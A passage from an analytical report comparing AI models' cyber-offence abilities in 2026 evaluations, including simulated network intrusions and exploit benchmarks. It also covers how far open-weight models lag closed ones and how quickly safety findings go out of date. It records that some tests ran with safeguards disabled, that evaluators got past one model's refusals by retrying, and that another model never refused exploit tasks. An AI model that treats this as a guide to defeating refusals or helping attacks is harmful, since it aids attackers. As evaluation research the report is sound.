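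All the successful runs also took place on this one network. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would complete 12 runs in a row only about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra is very probably reliable on Zero Energy. But more runs on the same network can't show how it would do on a different one.

Several other conditions favoured the models:

- AISI ran them with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't describe the versions that the public can use.
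- No security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the attack.
- AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects login credentials, because it worked poorly in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The goal was narrow. The models had to obtain one administrator credential, not steal data or stay hidden.

The simulated network was also small and kept everything on its own premises. Zero Energy does not test attacks on cloud services, which most organisations now use for at least part of their systems. The network had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten equipment that builds up in a real company, which may have made it harder to attack. The NCSC thinks it may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

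The lack of internet access also limited the models, and AISI says better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It therefore presents its findings as a minimum.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. That judgement relies on both AISI's test and the NCSC's knowledge of how weak many of those networks are.

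### A second evaluator's results

A jump from no successes to success in every completed run can exaggerate how much models have improved. If a range is just too hard for one model and just within reach of the next, a modest gain in ability can produce the whole jump. Tests with many tasks of varying difficulty measure the gain better. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several such tests.

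| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

FrontierCyber tests whether models can find previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so Irregular's difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model.

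GPT-6 Astra improved on every level except elite, where neither model solved anything. Its odds of success were about ten times as high on the easy challenges, but only two to three times as high on the medium and hard ones. On CyScenarioBench they were about four times as high. This is a very large gain for models released roughly two months apart, but it is less complete than the Zero Energy result suggests, because GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the medium and hard challenges.

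Irregular's percentages and the Zero Energy results show that closed models continued to improve quickly after Mythos Preview. They can't extend AISI's doubling-time estimate beyond April 2026, because they don't measure success against human working time. Finding out whether the doubling time is now shorter than 4.7 months would require a new set of long tasks, timed by human experts, that the best models still sometimes fail.

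## How far behind are open-weight models in cyber ability?

In 2026, the best open-weight models mostly reached a given level of cyber ability four to seven months after the best closed models. If the time horizon of closed models doubles every five months, an open-weight model with that lag can manage tasks roughly 40 to 60 per cent as long as those the best closed models can manage. The lag tends to be shorter on self-contained exercises than on long attacks, and in a few tests it almost disappears.

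### Four months on short tasks, seven on a long attack

AISI's July 2026 study is the most detailed comparison. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and compared the average success rates. The tasks included 18 at the lowest level, 25 for people with one to three years' experience in security, 19 for people with three to ten years' experience, and eight for experts.

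GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models from four months earlier. It did about as well as them at all four difficulty levels, so its average didn't come from doing unusually well on the easy tasks. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task and used all 96 tasks. Extra tokens can greatly raise a model's score, and open-weight models apparently use them no worse than closed models do on tasks of this length.

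AISI ran each model ten times on the 32-step range "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Results on AISI's other ranges were broadly similar.

V4 Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its own time. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the closed frontier on this test. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 well, but it understates how far behind V4 Pro is on long attacks.

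The security company Irregular saw a similar contrast when it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the company reports that the model did better on short technical tasks than on multi-stage attack scenarios or open-ended searches for vulnerabilities in real targets.

AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has only a few ranges. Limited elicitation may also have held the open-weight models back slightly, but refusals made little difference. V4 Pro sometimes refused narrow tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got answers by retrying a few times.

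The lag in months is also less precise than it looks, because AISI can only match an open-weight model to an existing closed model. GLM-5.2's two nearest matches were Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, which came out less than three months apart. If GLM-5.2's true ability on the range was between theirs, its lag was between four and seven months, but AISI had to match it to one model or the other. A small difference in performance can therefore move the estimate by almost three months.

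### A short lag and a large score gap

CAISI reached the same four-month estimate for GLM-5.2 with different tests, again with Opus 4.6 as the closest match. It used its IRT method to combine results from ExploitBench and CTF-Archive with older results from two other cyber benchmarks.

The two current benchmarks also show how far GLM-5.2 was behind the best closed models of the day.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
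|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, although it was only four months behind the closed frontier. It had caught up with where the frontier was just before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 jumped ahead in April.

GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 only approximately. On CTF-Archive, Opus 4.6 scored 46 per cent in CAISI's May evaluation of V4 Pro, seven points more than GLM-5.2. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference could be chance, but GLM-5.2 could also have been slightly more than four months behind.

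SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, also tested GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GPT-5.5 was already almost two months old when GLM-5.2 came out. If "a few months behind" means that GLM-5.2 matched a model from a few months before GPT-5.5, the lag would be almost two months longer than the phrase suggests, which is roughly in line with AISI and CAISI.

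CAISI also tested the versions of the models available to the public, with their safeguards on, on ten ExploitBench tasks. GLM-5.2 never refused to continue, although it refused most of a separate set of 30 openly malicious requests. A user whose requests trigger a closed model's safeguards may get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a stronger closed model, so the lag in ability can overstate the lag in what people can use.

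### Kimi K3 was three months behind, or five, or had not caught up

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and before it published the weights. They could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted. The assessment illustrates how much the lag depends on what testers count.

K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview was the first closed model to do this, in April, and GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By this measure, K3 was about three months behind.

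On average, however, K3 reached step 17. In AISI's April evaluation of Mythos Preview, that model averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. K3 therefore typically got about as far as Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier. The most capable US models in the joint assessment averaged 28.5 steps.

The average is the better measure here, since a single success in ten runs is mostly luck. A model with a 5 per cent chance of completing the range on each run would have about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. AISI never saw Opus 4.6 complete the range, but with so few runs it could easily have missed a small chance of success. The single success still matters because it shows that an open-weight model can complete the whole attack.

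On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent and K3 scored 32 per cent, which suggests a clear improvement between June and July. But these scores include credit for partial progress. The most serious result in the benchmark is arbitrary code execution, where the exploit lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 did not achieve this for any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the strongest models achieved it for 20 on average. Because K3 had no successes, its lag on this measure cannot be calculated.

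UK AISI and CAISI give K3's overall cyber score a wider margin of error than other models' scores because K3's is based only on ExploitBench. If K3 is better at other security work than at building exploits, its overall score is too low.

UK AISI and CAISI updated the assessment on 12 August. They don't list their changes, and the updated page still describes the release of K3's weights as planned for 27 July. It also says that four publicly released closed models had by then completed "The Last Ones", the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

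### Had GLM-5.3 caught up with the jump of April?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August after training it further on security tasks. It was the first open-weight model with a serious chance of matching Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

NIST, CAISI's parent body, estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, the cyber version of its general index, put the model six to seven months behind.

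The two- to three-month difference between the estimates matters because cyber ability jumped in April. NIST's estimate of four months puts GLM-5.3 level with the frontier in mid-April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were new, which implies that it had repeated that jump. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months implies that it had not, because the best match from January or early February would be a model like Opus 4.6.

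The way the months are counted could explain some of the difference between the two estimates, because a lag keeps growing until a better open-weight model comes out. GLM-5.2's lag had grown from four months to five by the time Moonshot released K3. If Epoch counted back from October instead of from GLM-5.3's release, a lag of six to seven months would give a date in March or April, and the two estimates would almost agree. The choice of release date also matters slightly, because Z.ai delayed the weights by two weeks for safety testing.

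GLM-5.3 does seem to have caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits. In the tests by Anthropic that Kumari described, it produced only six fewer complete exploits than Mythos Preview, with 410 attempts each. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much over half the time. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 was also only about three points below CAISI's score for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview came out in April, so the lag on this skill was about four months.

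Anthropic's counts can't be compared directly with the 20 of 41 in the joint K3 assessment, because the two tests covered different models and probably ran them in different ways. Mythos Preview succeeded in 14 per cent of Anthropic's attempts, while the strongest models in the joint assessment achieved code execution for about half of the vulnerabilities.

On long attacks, GLM-5.3 was much further behind the leading closed models. It completed only three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios, whereas GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all 12, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. Irregular did not give the three models identical tests. In August, K3 had become the first open-weight model to finish a whole scenario, so open-weight models were improving on long attacks too.

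Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Eight months is best read as an upper limit on the lag, because Irregular described GPT-5.2 only as the start of that progress, and GLM-5.3's closest match may be a later closed model.

Epoch AI and CAISI also disagree about whether open-weight models are further behind in cyber than in general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind in general ability and four months behind in cyber. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3's cyber lag was longer than the average general lag, which was four months from January to May 2026. The two findings cover different models and dates, and neither organisation's results are enough to say that cyber ability spreads faster or slower than general ability.

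### Tests where open-weight models nearly drew level

In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals compared models on two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax, which credits WIRED for the story, reports that a DeepSeek open-weight model achieved 73 per cent of the objectives. The best result, 81 per cent, came from GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved partners.

These percentages are averages over two different tests, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. In the first, the model had to get into a company's network through its public website. In the second, which was harder, it had to break into one company to reach another. OpenAI's model achieved 27 of the second test's 31 objectives, and DeepSeek's achieved 21.

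If both tests count equally, the averages imply that DeepSeek's model achieved about 78 per cent of the objectives in the easier test and OpenAI's about 75. OpenAI's lead came entirely from the harder test, where its model achieved 87 per cent and DeepSeek's 68. As in AISI's study, the gap appears as the attack gets longer.

Nikil Ravi, a researcher at Vals, concluded that open-weight models are starting to catch up with the restricted ones. But two networks are a small sample, and estimating the lag in months from a score gap would require results for older closed models on the same networks. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak also may not be the best model closed developers have. OpenAI announced another restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, that same month, and Alex Zenla of the security company Edera suspects that American developers have stronger unreleased systems.

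Later in November, two open-weight models did at least as well as every closed model tested by the Israeli security company A Security. The company built several web applications for the test, so that no model could have seen them in training, and planted 14 vulnerabilities in each. It gave each model the same 100 leads to follow up in each of three runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the vulnerabilities in every run. The other open-weight model, GLM-5.3, and Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 per cent per run, and the closed models from OpenAI and xAI found fewer.

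The test had 14 vulnerabilities, so the winner's lead of 93 per cent to 86 per cent was a single vulnerability, 13 against 12. A test where several models find nearly everything can't show which is best at harder work. A Security's own software also did part of the job by dividing the work among four agents and pointing them at specific leads. That removed much of the planning that open-weight models do badly elsewhere. The five closed models in the comparison came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, with none from Anthropic.

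In April, Lebovic cited Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as evidence against the claim that models distilled from American ones are always worse. His private security benchmark is too small to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but it supports the idea that an open-weight model can be as good as a recent closed one on some tasks.

### What the same work costs

Open-weight models are often much cheaper to run, though the saving varies widely.

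| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, one range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| AISI, one narrow task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| AISI, one narrow task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4 Pro: $0.28 |
| Vals, one attempt | GPT-6 Sol: $17 to $46 | DeepSeek: $2 to $3 |
| A Security, one confirmed vulnerability | $9.54 to $31.85 | V4.1 Flash: $0.81; GLM-5.3: $10.49 |

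AISI calculated its cost figures from the developers' advertised prices, but it ran the open-weight models through other providers, so it may have paid different amounts. Its costs per narrow task cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt. They therefore reflect the cost of work well within a model's ability, and are little guide to the cost of the hardest tasks it can manage.

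A Security's cost figures leave out several parts of a full scan, including the initial search for leads. In those figures, GLM-5.3 cost slightly more per vulnerability than Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cheapest of the closed models, so open-weight models aren't always cheaper than closed ones.

Evaluators normally give every model the same number of tokens, but a user is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. For the price of one range run with Opus 4.6, a user could run V4 Pro about 70 times. Extra runs help a model that sometimes succeeds, but not one that always gets stuck at the same step. A model that completes a range in 10 per cent of its runs, as K3 did, has about a 65 per cent chance of completing it at least once in ten runs, and about a 90 per cent chance in 22 runs. At equal cost, open-weight models are therefore closer to the frontier than the lag suggests, but only on tasks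 they sometimes solve.

### Is the lag narrowing?

Lyptus Research found that an open-weight model lagged closed models by 5.7 months, The Decoder reported. The model was Z.ai's GLM-5, according to 4o4-ai. In the same study, the length of tasks that models could handle doubled over the same period, so a closed model on the trend line could handle tasks about twice as long as GLM-5 could.

| Published | Source | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
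|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, from tests in 2025 | AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Internal cyber evaluations | 6 to 10 months |
| 2026 | Lyptus, in The Decoder | GLM-5 | Time horizons on 291 tasks | 5.7 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow tasks | 5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | "The Last Ones", average progress | More than 7 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
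| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones", average progress | Almost 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber score | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | "The Last Ones", first completion | About 3 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | "The Last Ones", average progress | About 5 months |
| September 2026 | NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's assessment | About 4 months |
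| September 2026 | Anthropic, in Kumari | GLM-5.3 | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | About 4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Irregular, in Help Net Security | GLM-5.3 | Multi-stage scenarios | At most 8 months |
| November 2026 | Vals, in Mediafax | DeepSeek | Two simulated networks | No lag measured (73% against 81%) |

The lags for K3, the "more than 7 months" for V4 Pro and the figures from Anthropic's and Irregular's tests are calculated from the release dates of the closest closed models. The testers did not publish them as lags.

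AISI provides the best evidence that the lag has narrowed, because it tested models from both 2025 and 2026 itself. On its narrow tasks, open-weight models were six to ten months behind in 2025 and four or five months behind in 2026. AISI hasn't named the open-weight models it tested in 2025 or published their scores, so outsiders can't check the earlier range. The lag may have fallen by as little as one month, which is within the method's error, or by as much as six.

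The evidence for long attacks is weaker. GLM-5.2's lag of almost seven months on "The Last Ones" is within the span AISI found for 2025, and V4 Pro's lag was longer. K3 then cut the lag in average progress to about five months, but that figure depends on ten runs of one cyber range.

The lag has shown little sign of narrowing further since the middle of 2026. The US government estimated it at about four months for both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. To keep the lag steady over that period, an open-weight developer had to improve faster than before, because the closed models that GLM-5.3 had to match included those of the April jump.

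The lag has probably narrowed since 2025 for short, well-defined security tasks, and is now four or five months. For long attacks, five to eight months is more realistic, and it is not clear that this has changed. The next informative comparison will be with GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model that completed AISI's hardest range. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model should reach Astra's level between January and April 2027.

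## Why does a cyber evaluation go out of date?

When testers find that an open-weight model can do something, the finding stays valid because nobody can recall the copies. But a failed test shows only that the model failed with the testers' software, budget and tasks. Readers often remember the failure as a limit on AI in general, and that belief can be wrong within months even though the test record is still accurate.

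### Stronger models appear

On CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 scored 23.5 per cent, GLM-5 scored 43.2 and GLM-5.1 scored 68.7. noze's *GLM-5.3* recorded these scores from the public leaderboard in August 2026. Z.ai ran all three models in Claude Code, so a change of harness probably doesn't explain the rise. GLM-4.7 missed about three-quarters of the flaws, but GLM-5.1 missed less than a third, so an evaluation of GLM-4.7 was a poor guide to what Z.ai's models could do two releases later. Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are higher still.

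The longer record of closed models shows the same thing. According to UK AISI, the best models in 2023 completed cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience. In 2025, they completed expert-level tasks for the first time.

### The same model does more

A result can also go out of date without a new model, because a better harness can make an existing model more capable. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* (2026), the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo compared several open-weight models with Claude Opus at finding software flaws. When he ran them in Claude Code, the open-weight models trailed Opus on the harder software, but a good harness closed most of the gap without any retraining.

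Iozzo also found that post-training mattered more than a model's architecture. GLM-5.1, the best open-weight model in his study, matched Opus on every measure. It has the same base model as GLM-5, but their CyberGym scores are 25 points apart. Z.ai also attributes GLM-5.3's large gain in building exploits to two months of post-training. Anyone with enough computing power can continue to train an open-weight model, so a test of the published version doesn't cover the versions other people will make from it.

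*Finding zero days with any model* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, makes a stronger claim for the harness. Its author built IronCurtain, an open-source framework for running AI agents. He reports using it to reproduce vulnerability findings that developers had presented as breakthroughs of their newest closed models. He did this with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. Finding a flaw is easier when someone already knows it exists, so his better evidence is that the same workflow also found new zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. However, he is describing his own product, and he doesn't claim that all models do equally well in it.

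Scores also depend on how much the testers tell the model about the flaw. CyberGym has several levels of context, and according to noze, the same model's score differs fivefold between the lowest and highest levels. A low score at a level with little context is therefore a poor guide to what the model can do for a user who already knows roughly where to look.

Users can also combine models. Lebovic found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 approach his ten private scenarios differently, and that their combined results match those of Claude Opus 4.7. But the pair had twice the token budget of either model alone, and two attempts solve more scenarios than one even when the models don't have different strengths. For example, two models that each solve a random half of the scenarios would together solve about three-quarters of them. The combined result still matters because an attacker can use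 both models and needs only one to succeed.

Budgets have a similar effect. In the Lyptus study, five times as many tokens raised one model's time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

### The price of an attempt falls

Some evaluations conclude that an attack is possible but impractical, and that conclusion depends on the price of each attempt. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 2 per cent of attempts. A tester who gives it five attempts will see only failures 90 per cent of the time. AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 an attempt on one set of narrow tasks. At that price, a success would cost an average of $625. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28 per task on the same set. With the same 2 per cent success rate, a success at that price would cost an average of $14.

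The real saving on hard tasks is probably smaller, because a failing model often uses its whole budget. Repeated attempts also require a way to recognise success, and they may set off alarms on a defended network. But the example shows that a task can go from impractical to cheap while the model's success rate stays the same.

The price of an attempt can change without an obvious change in the model's ability. Beam, the first open-weight model from the American company Reflection, has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026), Reflection claims that Beam needs three to four times less compute to run than many models of its class. If that is right, a user with a fixed budget could make three or four attempts with Beam for each attempt with a comparable model, a difference that a table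 listing only success rates would not show.

### The test saturates

The six longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite each take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt. Suppose a model could reliably solve only 61 per cent of the tasks of that length that AISI might have written. It would still have about a one in 20 chance of solving all six. Six tasks are therefore too few to distinguish a model that solves nearly everything of that length from one that fails on a substantial minority.

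AISI caps tokens and uses a simple harness, which helps keep scores below the ceiling but also makes the published horizon understate what a determined user could achieve.

Only the easy challenges are saturated in the suite Reflection used. The company tested Beam and other open-weight models on 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the security company Irregular: 14 easy, 21 medium, 14 hard and one at expert level. Most models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges, so those are now of little use for telling which model is better. The best two models solved 31 of the 50. No model solved more than six of the hard ones, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

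Abdulhamid and colleagues conclude that expert-level challenges are essentially out of reach, but the suite has only one such challenge, and one of the models solved it. A single task can't support a claim about a whole level of difficulty, so the conclusion was already weak when Reflection published it.

Beam solved nine of the 14 easy challenges, fewer than most of its rivals, but the second-highest number of hard ones. This seems odd for a suite of this kind, and some of the easy failures may come from the harness rather than a lack of skill. Reflection used its general-purpose harness, Mirror, which it had not tuned for security work. It acknowledges that a stronger harness could raise the score materially, but argues that the drop from medium to hard challenges is too steep for this to change its conclusion. Iozzo found that a better harness helped most on the harder software, which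 is a reason for caution about this argument.

### The comparison moves

Many evaluations judge a model against other models, so their results can change meaning when the other models improve. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, XBOW, a company that makes automated tools for testing network security, thought GLM-5.2 was not a second Mythos but would have been one six months earlier. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so in December 2025 GLM-5.2 would have been about two months ahead of the closed frontier instead of four months behind. XBOW exaggerates a little, because a two-month lead would have been much smaller than the jump Mythos Preview made, but it is right about the timing.

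Reflection defines a model's risk partly by comparing it with other open-weight models. It rates Beam's risk in cyber offence as "Limited", which means that the model doesn't materially expand threats "relative to comparable open-weight models" or shift the balance between attackers and defenders. In its safety tests, Reflection compared Beam with models including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Irregular tested Beam independently and reported average success rates of 43 to 60 per cent on different categories of individual tasks, but Beam completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam, "in its tested form", did not materially alter the threat.

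This comparison makes sense when deciding whether to publish one model. If attackers can already download GLM-5.3, a weaker model gives them little they don't have. Since nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, that argument will be just as strong in a year.

But the rating doesn't limit how dangerous open-weight models can become, because its baseline is the most capable open-weight release, even if that release's developer never assessed the risk. If open-weight models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the pace AISI estimated for closed models, next year's best model could handle tasks 5.9 times as long as this year's best can, and the following year's could handle tasks 34 times as long as this year's. In each of those years, a new model that only equaled the best existing open-weight model would add nothing to the threat by this standard.

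Small steps can have the same effect. If each new model has a horizon 10 per cent longer than that of the best available model, its developer can argue that the difference is immaterial. After 12 such releases, the horizon has more than tripled. Reflection's framework also includes the balance between attackers and defenders, which could in principle reveal this drift, but only if someone measures it separately from the ranking of models.

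The makers of Apertus 1.5, a Swiss family of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, also rely partly on a comparison. They gave the security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland early access, and gave outside evaluators copies whose refusals they had removed. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company found the models of limited use for attacks and "significantly below other common open-weight models". The models also failed too often at producing output in the strict formats that automated attacks need.

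That ranking will hold up well, because other open-weight models stay available and new ones are likely to be stronger, but the reason for the low ranking may not last. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against misuse of Apertus is its limited ability, not its training to refuse. They also say they didn't design the post-training for agents and left tool use out of the reinforcement learning. Someone else could add that training, since the weights and recipes are public. The practical risk is small, because a user would probably find it easier to download a better model. Still, "too weak to misuse" describes the released version, not everything people could build from it.

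The wording of a finding also affects how easy it is to use later. UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models", so a reader in 2027 has to work out which models were the most recent in July 2026. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 is easier to use because it names a specific model.

### How long does a safety margin last?

If the time horizon grows steadily, simple arithmetic shows how long a finding should hold. Let the horizon today be h, and let it double every D months. Suppose an evaluation finds that tasks m times longer than today's horizon are out of reach. The finding fails when the horizon reaches m × h, which happens after

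lifetime in months = D × log2(m).

Here log2(m) is the number of doublings needed to grow by a factor of m.

| Margin m | Lifetime if D = 4.7 months | Lifetime if D = 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.7 months | 4.7 months |
| 2 | 4.7 months | 8 months |
| 4 | 9.4 months | 16 months |
| 8 | 14.1 months | 24 months |

The two doubling times are AISI's estimates from February 2026 and November 2025. Turning the formula round gives the margin that a finding needs in order to last T months:

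m = 2^(T/D).

A finding needs a margin of about 5.9 to last a year at the faster pace, and about 2.8 at the slower one. For example, if the best model's horizon is two hours, an evaluator who wants to rule out an attack for a year at the faster pace needs evidence about attacks that take a human expert almost 12 hours.

"Out of reach" here means only that a model doesn't reach the stated success rate, which is 80 per cent in AISI's case. On the S-shaped curve that researchers use for horizons, with the slope k set to 1, a model still succeeds about 67 per cent of the time on tasks twice as long as its 80 per cent horizon. An attacker wouldn't consider that a failure, though a business that wants a dependable assistant might.

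Tasks that models almost never complete are more relevant to an attacker. If the best model succeeds at a task 5 per cent of the time, a doubling time of 4.7 months and the same slope would raise the success rate to 20 per cent in less than 11 months and 50 per cent in 20 months. These figures depend heavily on the slope, which testers know least about for very long tasks.

### What a sudden jump does

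The formula assumes steady growth, but capability rises in jumps of different sizes as new models are released. A model that multiplies the horizon by J immediately uses up D × log2(J) months of the evaluation's lifetime. With D at 4.7 months, a model that triples the horizon uses up 7.4 months.

In November 2025, AISI's estimate of the doubling time was eight months, so an evaluator would have expected a finding with a margin of 2.8 to last a year. At the 4.7-month pace, it would have lasted only seven months, until June 2026. By April, steady growth would have reduced the margin to about 1.35, so any model more than 35 per cent above the trend would have made the finding out of date. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out that month, well above the trend, so the finding would probably have lasted five months instead of 12.

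A change in the test conditions can act like a jump. The larger token budget in the Lyptus study multiplied the model's horizon by 3.4, so a finding with a twofold margin at the smaller budget would have been wrong at the larger one on the day of the test. A finding would need a margin of about 20-fold (5.9 × 3.4) to stay valid for a year at the faster pace and through such a change in budget. Few tests could support that margin. For a model with a two-hour horizon, the evaluator would need tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and the longest task in AISI's narrow suite takes 12.

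The doubling time is also uncertain. With AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months, the margin needed for a year could be anywhere from 5.3 to 7.6, instead of 5.9. That uncertainty is small compared with the effect of a jump or a larger budget.

### When the ability reaches open-weight models

Suppose open-weight models follow closed ones with a constant lag of L months. A finding from a test of the best closed model then lasts L months longer for open-weight models:

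lifetime for open-weight models = D × log2(m) + L.

With a twofold margin, a doubling time of 4.7 months and a lag of four to seven months, the evaluation stays valid for about nine to 12 months. The lag extends this period only if the testers measured the best closed model. If they measured an open-weight model, the margin starts from that model's lower horizon and the original formula applies.

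The lag also helps readers interpret old reports about closed models. If it is four to seven months, an ability that a closed model had a year ago has been within reach of open-weight models for five to eight months. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fits this estimate. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did about as well on AISI's narrow tasks in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 got about as far on the range "The Last Ones" in June. By late November 2026, a year after Opus 4.5's release, open-weight models had been roughly level with it for seven months on the narrow tasks and a little over five months on the range.

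This rule depends on the lag staying constant, but the lag has varied. With the lag of six to ten months that AISI found in 2025, the ability would have been available for only two to six months. Open-weight models can also take longer to catch up after a jump in ability. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after about four months, but it completed only three of Irregular's 13 long scenarios, so the rule may give too early a date for long attacks.

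### Old results can also be too alarming

Some changes make an old result overstate the present danger. Developers patch flaws, so an attack that worked in a test may fail on current software. CyberGym used models to search for new flaws in 60 software projects and found 759 crashes in versions that already had the patch for the benchmark's known flaw. Only 35 of the crashes (about 5 per cent) still occurred in the latest versions, according to noze, and they led to nine separate zero-days that people confirmed by hand.

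Patches fix particular flaws, though, and leave the model's skill intact. An updated copy of Chrome should be free of most or all of the flaws in ExploitBench. A high score on that benchmark is still worrying because a model that can exploit those flaws can probably exploit similar new ones. People who haven't installed the patches also remain exposed to the old flaws.

A stronger defence can make the same goal harder to reach. AISI's Zero Energy network had no security updates from September 2026 onwards, and a later version might not have the routes that the GPT-6 Astra models found in November. Defenders who get early access to a capable model, as some did with Mythos Preview, can also find and fix flaws before attackers do. If they fix enough, an attacker who gets an equally good open-weight model a few months later will have fewer easy targets.

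The formula can include better defences. Suppose they double the length of the work an attack requires every H months. The margin then shrinks more slowly, as if the horizon had a longer doubling time:

effective doubling time = 1 ÷ (1/D − 1/H).

If D is 4.7 months and defences double the required work every 12 months (H), the effective doubling time is 7.7 months, so a twofold margin lasts three months longer. If defences improved as fast as the models, the margin would never run out. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured H, and it differs between a well-run bank and a small business with old equipment.

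Changes to the tests can make it look as though defences have improved when they haven't. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges, and models may score lower on the new versions. Lower scores wouldn't mean that the models had got worse or that real networks had become safer.

### What stays valid

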